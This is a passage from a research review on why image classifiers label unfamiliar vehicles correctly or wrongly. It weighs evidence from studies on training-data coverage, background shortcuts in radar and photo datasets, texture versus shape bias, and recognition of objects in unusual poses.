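Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds the same number of points to accuracy. If b were 10 points, raising accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent would take a hundred times as many pictures. The relation still held when the team deleted the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test sets, although accuracy fell substantially overall.

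More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training collections. Udandarao and colleagues made a new test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap narrowed for the larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a rare snake is also easy to confuse with other snakes.

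The word "motorcycle" must be common in any large web collection, but the name of a motorcycle model that nobody had announced when the data was collected would not appear. A classifier trained on web-scale data could therefore easily label the machine "motorcycle" but be unable to name the specific model, except perhaps by guessing from the badge. The study did not count types within a category, so it leaves open whether accuracy on an enclosed electric motorcycle follows the count for all motorcycles or the much smaller count for enclosed electric ones.

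### Distortions that are rare on the web

If models succeed only on images like those in their training data, web-scale models should do badly on pictures unlike anything on the web. Such pictures are hard to find. ImageNet-C, a standard test of damaged photographs, uses noise, blur, bad weather and digital artefacts, all of which appear in the web-scale dataset LAION. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that they thought very unlikely to occur even in a dataset that large.

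They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, including "car & truck" but not motorcycles. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives results for a large network trained on about two billion captioned web pictures and then on ImageNet. The last column shows its accuracy after further training on pictures with the same distortions.

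| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Covers parts with patches of other pictures | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the picture from bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Lays squares, circles and stars over it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
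| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The best models did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. They did about equally well on the other three distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. Models and people often made mistakes on different pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues think the models very likely use background pixels among other cues.

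These results are hard to explain by training coverage alone. Models that match people on distortions they have probably never trained on must have learned something that carries over. But familiarity still matters a lot, since further training raised the network's average accuracy over the six distortions from 57 to 88 per cent. The evidence that the distortions are absent from the web is also indirect. The team relied on the low scores and on a statistical measure of distance between collections, which put LAION-C at about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C at about 40. The distortions are also applied to familiar objects, such as an ordinary car covered in stickers.

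### Photographs newer than the training data

Testing a model on pictures from after its training data ends is the closest thing to testing it on newly launched products. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) added dates to 12.7 billion captioned web pictures from 2014 to 2022 in *TiC-CLIP*. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose data ran to 2020, with public CLIP models whose data ran to 2022.

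OpenAI's models did about 8 per cent worse than the newer ones at matching pictures from 2021 and 2022 to their captions. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19 and small for pictures from Flickr. When the models classified pictures using ImageNet's labels, the gap was about 1 per cent across all categories. For motor vehicles, it was about 4 per cent according to the paper's main text and about 7 per cent according to its appendix. Vehicles evidently change faster than most things in ImageNet, though the two groups of models differed in more than the age of their data.

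Garg and colleagues also trained their own models year by year, adding each new year's pictures to the old ones. They tested every model on pictures from every year, including years later than its training data.

| Size of the original picture pool | All categories, same year | All categories, later years | Motor vehicles, same year | Motor vehicles, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 million | 14.7% | 10.6% | 31.7% | 23.7% |
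| About 1 billion | 38.3% | 34.4% | 56.6% | 50.9% |
| About 12 billion | 56.7% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 63.8% |

At every size, models were less accurate on vehicle pictures from later years, but the drop shrank from 8.0 points to 3.6 as the training runs grew. The largest models did better on these later pictures than the middle-sized ones did on pictures from their own year. That fits the coverage reading well, although the larger runs also used much more computation.

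The drops are only a rough guide to the effect of new designs. The averages for later years come mostly from the earliest classifiers in each series, which had also had the least training. A web page from 2022 may show a motorcycle from 1995, so the vehicles may be less new than the dates suggest. The labels are narrow, such as "moped" and "minibus", so a classifier could make errors that it wouldn't make if it only had to answer "motorcycle". The photographs also changed, with fewer objects on plain white backgrounds in later years.

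A cleaner test would use only vehicles launched after the training data's cutoff date. Each could be compared with an older vehicle from the same maker, photographed in the same street and light. The researchers would also record how similar each vehicle was to its closest match in the training data, so that they could separate the effect of a new launch date from that of a new appearance.

### Whether a new picture ever lies between the old ones

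People sometimes put the coverage reading in mathematical terms and say that a network only interpolates, meaning that it fills in the space between its training examples. In the usual formal definition, a new picture x is a case of interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training pictures x₁ to x_N. That means someone could produce it as a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

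For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Anything outside is extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition interpolation almost never happens with pictures. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of the existing points if there are more than 2^(d/2) / d of them, and almost certainly outside it if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. CLIP's 400 million pictures would be enough for roughly 70 dimensions, but a 100-by-100-pixel colour picture has 30,000.

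Real photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked ImageNet. They used a trained network to describe each picture with 512 features, and looked at a few of these at a time. With 10 features, 90 per cent of test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, but this fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that generalising in many dimensions requires extrapolation even without distribution shift. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull useless as a test once the dimensions outnumber the examples. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test pictures fall outside the hull, even with 64 features, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

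That qualification matters because a point can be outside the hull and still be very close to the training examples. For example, if a polygon has a thousand corners on a circle, every other point on the circle lies outside the polygon, even one very close to a corner. By the same definition, a second photograph of a familiar motorcycle is extrapolation just as much as the first photograph of a new one. The result therefore refutes the claim that networks only interpolate in this sense, but it doesn't show that they can handle unfamiliar vehicles.

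The coverage reading has to rest instead on the distance between pictures, which depends on how one describes them. Two photographs of one motorcycle from opposite sides may differ more in their pixels than photographs of a motorcycle and a bicycle taken from the same side. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP's own features, which training had already shaped to bring pictures with similar captions together. If next year's motorcycle is close to older ones in those features, the breadth of the data partly explains this, but so does what the network learned about which differences to ignore. A network whose features mostly recorded the background would place the new motorcycle close to a bicycle on the same street, however many motorcycles its training data contained.

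## Which parts of the image decide the label

A network might label a new motorcycle correctly because it recognizes the motorcycle itself or because it relies on a motorcycle's usual surroundings. How much a correct label should favor one explanation over the other depends on how likely that label was under each, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate this.

Suppose a classifier has three labels, car, bicycle and motorcycle, and there are only two possibilities about it. Either it has learned the category, or it responds to a helmeted rider on a road. Before the test, the two are equally likely. A tester can photograph the new motorcycle in the street with a rider, or alone in an empty white room. These are invented chances of a correct label:

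| Photograph | If it has learned the category | If it responds to rider and road |
|---|---|---|
| In the street, with a rider | 95% | 93% |
| Alone in a white room | 90% | 30% |

The odds after a correct label are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two chances:

P(category | correct) / P(shortcut | correct) = [P(correct | category) / P(correct | shortcut)] × [P(category) / P(shortcut)]

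For the street photograph the ratio is 95/93, so a correct label raises the probability that the network has learned the category from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Ten correct labels in ten streets would raise it only to about 55 per cent. In the white room, the chance of an error is 10 per cent if the network has learned the category and 70 per cent if it hasn't, so a single correct label raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 12.5 per cent.

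Real networks rarely fit either description completely. The white room is also an imperfect test, because manufacturers' press pictures often show a motorcycle against plain white, and a web-scale model may have learned to associate that background with motorcycles. Still, the photographs worth testing are those for which the two descriptions imply different labels. Researchers make such pictures by removing, replacing or altering one part of the image at a time.

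### Radar images without the vehicle

The clearest experiment of this kind on vehicles uses radar images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks on two collections. One was MSTAR, the military vehicle collection used in the variant tests described earlier. The other was the newer ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 models of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of scene. Images in both collections are 128 pixels wide and show one vehicle surrounded by echoes from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter.

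Shaya trained separate networks on four kinds of input:

- the full image
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle blacked out
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square blacked out
- the mask position only, a map of which pixels the background-only image leaves visible, with no radar data in it

The square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Its position could still help the network identify the vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always in the centre, and the fourth input measures how much it helps. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Each number is an average over three random seeds.

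| Test | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only images kept only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, yet the network classified the missing vehicle correctly almost three times out of four. Masking a smaller square, which left more ground visible, gave nearly the same accuracy (74.9 per cent). The identifying information is therefore spread throughout the clutter rather than only at the vehicle's edge. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch also reached 62 per cent accuracy from the frame alone, so the effect does not depend on a large, pre-trained network.

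Radar engineers have known about the MSTAR clutter for two decades. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues, whom Shaya credits, showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared between the training and test images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf add that the usual remedy, cropping, makes papers hard to compare, because teams crop to different sizes and may leave some background in. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that background can lower accuracy even within MSTAR. When two older networks were trained on crops of four sizes, accuracy fell steadily as the crops included more ground. Shaya's network did slightly better with the full image than with the vehicle alone, but both scores were so close to 100 per cent that the difference hardly matters.

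ATRNet-STAR's makers intended it to be harder than MSTAR, which they criticised for its single grass field. But its standard test has the same problem, since accuracy with the vehicle removed was 25 times chance. The random split between training and test images may contribute, because Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. The test images therefore probably include many patches of ground that are also in the training images.

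A different split of the same collection puts two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) in the training set and three cluttered ones (factory, urban and woodland) in the test set. Accuracy on full images fell from 96.8 per cent on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. Blacking out the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by eight points, with gains in all three, so the background there had been leading the network to wrong answers.

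Most of the loss remained with the "vehicle only" images, perhaps partly because they still included ground and shadow. The typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, but the square was 80 pixels wide, so ground and shadow filled roughly two-thirds of it.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained to fill in hidden portions of about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it was 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR than ConvNeXt, which started from photographs. The two were about equal on full images. In the new scenes, SARATR-X's accuracy was 16.8 per cent on full images and 26.1 per cent on the vehicle alone. Shaya concludes that radar pretraining increased the reliance on background. One untested explanation is that filling in hidden portions of radar images teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain.

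The same study varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles did not help. When 30 of the 40 vehicles had training images at the test angle and ten did not, accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent at the widest gap. The network assigned almost 90 per cent of their images to one of the other 30 vehicles, apparently because it had learned to associate that angle with those 30.

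These percentages don't apply to camera images, because the labels are specific models rather than broad categories, the images have no colour, and the teams that collected them may have placed vehicles in ways never seen on a street. The pattern across scenes does apply. A background that helps the network at the places where a team collected its data can mislead it elsewhere, as it did for the camera traps. A traffic classifier would be at similar risk if most of its motorcycle pictures came from one dealer's forecourt. The same controls can also be used with camera images, and they need only a box around each vehicle and some extra training runs.

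### Cutting vehicles out of photographs

Blacking out half a photograph produces an unnatural picture. Pasting the object onto a different background produces a more natural one, although it leaves rough edges. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this second method on ImageNet photographs in nine categories, including "vehicle", which covers 42 types.

They pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one from another picture of the same category and one from a picture of a randomly chosen category. Both versions have rough edges from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background. The table shows results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ImageNet's thousand narrow labels and the other on only the nine categories. Random guessing would be correct 11 per cent of the time.

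| Test picture | Trained on a thousand labels | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of the same category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The first network lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. The second row shows that 14 of those points were lost even when the background came from the right category, so the whole drop can't safely be attributed to the background. Some of those 14 may still be due to the background, since a jeep can be placed on a railway track and still have a background from the vehicle category.

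The network with nine labels depended on the background more than twice as much as the thousand-label network, with a gap of 14.3 points between the two kinds of pasted picture against 6.0. This is a concern for a classifier that only has to answer "motorcycle", "car" or "bicycle". Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations, that narrow labels force a network to look at the object and that the thousand-label network had more training pictures. Each explained at most a little of the difference, and they left the question open.

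Xiao and colleagues also sorted the pictures individually. In about 35 per cent of them, a network trained on the ordinary pictures classified the whole photograph correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. They say the network needs the background to classify these pictures correctly, though rough edges must account for some of the errors. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network give the background's category instead. This figure describes the worst case, while the table shows the average.

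More encouragingly, they found that more accurate networks were better at using backgrounds but also less easily misled by them. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on the original images.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how closely objects were related to their backgrounds, instead of only comparing matching and mismatched backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes using software, and inserted other objects that were progressively less related to the original. To measure how related two objects were, they compared the weights that ten existing classifiers use for each of ImageNet's thousand labels. All 35 networks in the test, including CLIP, became steadily less accurate as the object and background grew less related. Accuracy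 fell by between 9 and 19 points from the most related pairs to the least related. Measures based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the steady decline does not hold for every measure of how related an object and background are.

This study also includes a test similar to the white room. The networks' accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain white, black or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. With backgrounds alone, six representative networks averaged 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among a thousand labels. These networks rely mainly on the object and get some help from the background, which puts them between the two extremes in the Bayesian example but nearer to the first.

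Street backgrounds may be less of a problem for classifiers than forests. In Bersch and colleagues' test, accuracy fell overall as the object became less related to the scene, and natural scenes caused most of this decline. With some backgrounds, more often man-made ones, accuracy rose instead. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

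The researchers also examined one of the networks, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and combines what it finds in them. In some of its mistakes, many patches still pointed to the right object, but the network lost that evidence when it combined them. Giving more weight to the patches recovered up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. But in most of the extra errors at large distances, few patches pointed to the right object.

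### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

CLIP models did well on the shifted tests in the previous section, but this may not mean that they avoid such shortcuts. Researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that this favoured CLIP. They built CounterAnimal, a test designed around CLIP's weaknesses.

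The team collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one small CLIP model on all the photographs. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds, they kept the animal and put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

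Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. Those with the same mid-sized architecture dropped by 14 to 21 points, depending on their training data, while that architecture trained on ImageNet dropped by 10. Training CLIP on five times as many web pictures barely reduced the drop (from 20.9 to 20.0 points), but more carefully filtered collections reduced it to 16.1 and 14.4. This counts against a simple version of the coverage reading, in which more pictures would be enough.

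The comparison with ImageNet networks does not show that CLIP generally depends more on backgrounds than they do. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the hard photographs because a CLIP model had trouble with them, so other CLIP models were likely to have trouble too, whatever the cause. The comparison does show that CLIP has weaknesses of its own.

It is also unclear whether the background causes the loss. Polar bears on grass may differ from those on snow in pose, distance and light. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces a way to check, which groups similar patches of the picture, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the match between the picture and the chosen label weakens. The paper attributes an error to the background if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

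By this measure, the background caused 6.2 per cent of CLIP's errors in the easy group and 7.3 per cent in the hard group. CLIP mislabelled 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, so background errors affected about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of the photographs in each group. They explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of its mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a similar result. Two of the stronger CLIP models still had gaps of around 10 and 6 per cent when a method isolated the animal from its background.

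Agarwal and colleagues may undercount background errors, though. When two animals look almost alike, a little background can determine which label the classifier chooses, even if most of the evidence for that label comes from the animal. Their method would not count such a mistake as a background error.

The COVAR test set includes vehicles such as locomotives and airships. Its creators used an AI image editor to place objects of 33 kinds in 20 settings, which lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 24 points on average. The drop was close to zero for some kinds of object and more than 50 points for others. The background caused about 16 per cent of that model's errors, and about 34 per cent when the objects were made smaller. A model can therefore rely on the vehicle when it fills the picture but on the surroundings when it is far away, as it is in most traffic-camera images.

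CLIP also has shortcuts unrelated to scenery. *From What to How* (2025) examined the internal components of several CLIP models and found more than 220 cases of systematic failure. The models were less vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to misleading visual cues, but much more vulnerable to ambiguous names, such as "crane", and to writing in the picture. A badge or slogan on a motorcycle's tank could therefore affect CLIP's label more than that of a network that never learned from text.

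### Texture or shape

A shortcut can also be a feature of the vehicle itself. If a network recognised motorcycles by chrome and engine fins, it would correctly label next year's petrol model in any surroundings, including the white room, but fail on an electric one with smooth plastic panels.

Geirhos, Michaelis and their colleagues reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNet-50, tend to classify images by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface of another, to make images whose shape and texture matched different categories. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and its next most likely labels were a lemur and a black swan. People mostly classified the images by shape. When the researchers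 trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it learned to use shape as well, so the preference for texture came from the training data rather than the design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this very influential result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "texture" in these images also carried colour and bits of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. They add that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also object to testing networks with conflicting cues, because a network may follow the most conspicuous cue when two conflict, yet depend on the other one in ordinary pictures.

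They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as the curve of a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced the texture, and converting the picture to grey removed the colour. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and also showed them to 20 people, with each photograph visible for a fifth of a second. The table gives relative accuracy.

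| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on images without fine texture but lost nearly three-quarters of it on images whose small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

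That would be fairly encouraging for recognising a new motorcycle, since its wheels, forks and handlebars are parts of the machine that earlier models have too. The network also kept 83 per cent of its accuracy with the pieces in the wrong places, so its labels seem to depend only loosely on how the parts are arranged. This seems slightly at odds with the car neuron described earlier, which needs windows above wheels, although a three-by-three piece can be large enough to contain both.

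The tests in the columns are not equally severe, however. By the researchers' own measures on ImageNet photographs, shuffling a six-by-six grid left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Comparing networks with people within one column avoids this problem, because both were tested on the same altered pictures. When the texture was weakened, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent. These results still support the older claim that such networks use texture more than people do, even if "biased towards texture" overstates it.

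CLIP came closest to people in this test, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions leads to more human-like use of features. They also cite earlier work that found vision-language models closer to people in their use of shape. The table only weakly supports the idea that captions explain CLIP's result. DeiT, which was trained without captions, is within three points of CLIP in every column, and Fang and colleagues earlier traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images rather than to the language.

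The cues a classifier uses also depend on the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on satellite images, it relied more on texture. A classifier trained on aerial images of vehicles might therefore use different cues from one trained on street-level images.

### When a sufficient cue is not the one in use

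Some of these experiments can show that a cue is sufficient, and others that it is in use. A cue is sufficient if a network trained on it alone can label pictures well above chance. It is in use if changing only that cue changes the label a trained network gives.

Shaya's background-only figures measure how well a network can classify images from the background alone. The network that scored 73.3 per cent on MSTAR was trained on images without vehicles, so it could learn only from the background clutter. A network trained on full images could in principle ignore the clutter completely, because the vehicle is also enough to determine the label. Similarly, SARATR-X can extract more from the ground than ConvNeXt can, but its higher accuracy without the vehicle does not show that it uses the ground more when a vehicle is present.

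A tester has to alter the pictures after training to find out which parts a network uses. Belloni and colleagues did this on MSTAR, in a study that Shaya summarises. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the background clutter, and to 27 per cent when they masked the vehicle. The classifier seems to have needed both, although a black area where there had always been grass is a strange input and could itself cause errors. Xiao and colleagues' pasted pictures are better evidence because every part of them comes from a photograph. Shaya's test in new scenes is also evidence about what a network uses, because the full-image network did worse there than one that had much less background to use.

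Removing a cue can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose a network normally uses both the engine and the outline to recognise motorcycles, but can recognise them equally well by either. Removing one barely reduces accuracy because the other is still there, so a tester who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Burgert and colleagues therefore also suppressed two cues together. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

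The white-room test has the same limitation. A correct label there shows that the motorcycle alone is enough for the network to produce that label, but not that the network would still produce it if the surroundings pointed to another one. If "boat" were also one of its possible labels, the network might label the motorcycle correctly in the white room and still output "boat" when the same motorcycle stood on a jetty.

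## What happens when the vehicle looks less like the training examples

Placing a vehicle on a jetty changes only its surroundings. Researchers can also change the vehicle's appearance, by turning it, resizing it or altering its parts, and measure how accuracy falls as it looks less like the vehicles in the training data. Accuracy should decline differently under each of the three readings of a correct label.

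A network that has learned the category should stay accurate as long as people can recognize the motorcycle. If it has learned a shortcut, its accuracy depends on whether the feature it relies on is still present after the change, as chrome is when the motorcycle is on its side. If broad training data explains the success, accuracy should fall gradually as pictures become less like the nearest training pictures, and a broader collection should slow the fall.

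### Vehicles in random poses

Turning a motorcycle on its side changes the picture without changing the object. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to try this with millions of poses. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30. Most of these were vehicles, including a motor scooter, and the rest included traffic lights and park benches.

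They first checked that the network, Inception-v3, could recognise the models in ordinary views. With the objects upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees, it labelled 83 per cent of the pictures correctly, slightly more than its 77 per cent on ImageNet photographs. They then drew random poses, each defined by three angles and three position coordinates, one of which set the object's distance from the camera. Every object appeared in three million pictures, under three kinds of lighting and against a plain background.

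| Object | Random poses labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Motor scooter | 20.5% |
| Forklift | 5.2% |
| Fire engine | 4.3% |
| School bus | 3.5% |
| Pickup | 0.9% |
| Jeep | 0.3% |
| Median of all 30 objects | 3.1% |

The network classified the scooter more accurately than any other vehicle, but still mislabelled it in four poses out of five. It assigned very high confidence to some of its wrong labels. It labelled a fire engine "school bus" in one pose and "fireboat" in another, both with a confidence of 0.98.

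These figures overstate the problem for a classifier that only has to answer "motorcycle". Many random poses put the object far from the camera, where it looks tiny, and most correct answers came when it was close. ImageNet's labels are also narrow, so a minivan labelled "minibus" counts as an error.

A second test used the object detector YOLOv3, which has broader labels, including a single label, "motorcycle", that covers scooters. It was right on all 36 ordinary views of the scooter, but on only 28 per cent of 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. It did much worse on larger vehicles, labelling the trailer truck "truck" in 2 per cent of such poses and the school bus "bus" in 0.3 per cent. Broader labels therefore remove only some of the errors, although these were poses on which another network had already failed.

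Alcorn and colleagues started with poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and found that tilting the object by about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error. But the starting poses were random, so the network may already have been close to an error in many of them.

The graphics don't seem to be the main cause of the errors. The team collected 150 real photographs that the network had mislabelled and reproduced them with the 3D models. When the photograph showed the object in an unusual way, the network also mislabelled 98 per cent of the reproductions.

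These failures suggest that the network had not learned "school bus" as a solid object that can point in any direction. They fit the car neuron described earlier, which responds only when windows appear above wheels. They also fit the coverage reading, because the team searched ImageNet's training photographs for some of the failed poses and found nothing similar. They are weaker evidence for a shortcut, since a network that relied only on paint or surface texture should have recognized turned vehicles more often.

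Alcorn and colleagues then added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects of the same types, it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. Training on about 1,300 pictures of one object in unusual poses evidently did little to help the network recognise another object of the same type. The test may understate how well the method can work, though, because there was only one training object of each type. The added pictures also shared a plain grey background, which the network could have used to tell them apart from ordinary photographs.

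### Familiar objects photographed at odd angles

The best-known test with real photographs is ObjectNet, which D'Amour and colleagues used in their comparison of random seeds. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) randomised each object's background, rotation and viewpoint so that a network could not rely on where an object usually appears. According to the benchmark site Codesota, the collection has about 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, and about 113 of those kinds are also in ImageNet.

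Classifiers' performance on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 per cent lower than on other benchmarks, even though its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. Later models do much better. In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported 72.3 per cent accuracy on ObjectNet for their best CLIP model, compared with 32.6 per cent for a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training pictures, so the improvement favours the coverage reading.

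ObjectNet is only indirect evidence about motorcycles. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move, which excludes cars and motorcycles. Background, rotation and viewpoint also change together, so the overall drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of pose. They rendered 17 objects, including a jeep, a fire engine and a mountain bike, rotating each about one axis at a time. They kept the distance fixed to avoid the tiny objects in Alcorn and colleagues' pictures. All 38 networks they tested were less accurate on the rotated objects than on nearly upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, and by 29.5 on average.

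The type of network made little difference, but the amount of training data mattered. The network that lost the least accuracy was trained with 300 million pictures. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did somewhat worse, so more pictures alone were not enough. Abbas and Deny suggest that the training procedure helped, because the best network was also trained on rotated and skewed copies of its pictures. It still labelled the mountain bike a "unicycle" in many poses and called a tank turned by 90 degrees a "shield".

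Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees and recovered somewhat at larger angles, perhaps because an object turned by 180 degrees often has an outline closer to the usual one. This fits the coverage reading if distance means how different the picture looks rather than how far the object has turned.

Abbas and Deny also combined changes. If a network's errors on turned objects and on resized objects are independent, its accuracy when both change should be

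P(correct, turned and resized) = P(correct, turned) × P(correct, resized)

If the two accuracies multiply, a network that is right 80 per cent of the time on turned objects and 70 per cent on resized ones should be right 56 per cent of the time on objects that are both. This rule predicted most of the networks' results well, but it can overestimate accuracy for other combinations, such as the unseen shapes in unfamiliar surroundings that Zhao and colleagues tested. An unconventional motorcycle lying in a ditch could therefore be much harder to classify than either change alone suggests.

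The networks make fewer errors when the angles are less extreme. Abbas and Deny tested them on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large collections scored nearly the same on both. A new motorcycle standing upright at a junction is much more like the objects in these videos than the ones in random poses.

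### What people recognise in a glimpse

A large loss of accuracy would be weaker evidence against the classifiers if people also struggled with these pictures. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing the same 147 rendered pictures to 24 people and 12 AI models. The pictures showed 51 objects, including a scooter, a forklift and a garbage truck. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would be right half the time.

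Everyone took a timed test and then an untimed one with the same pictures. In the timed test, half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard then replaced the picture, meant to interrupt further processing of the image in the brain.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
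| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

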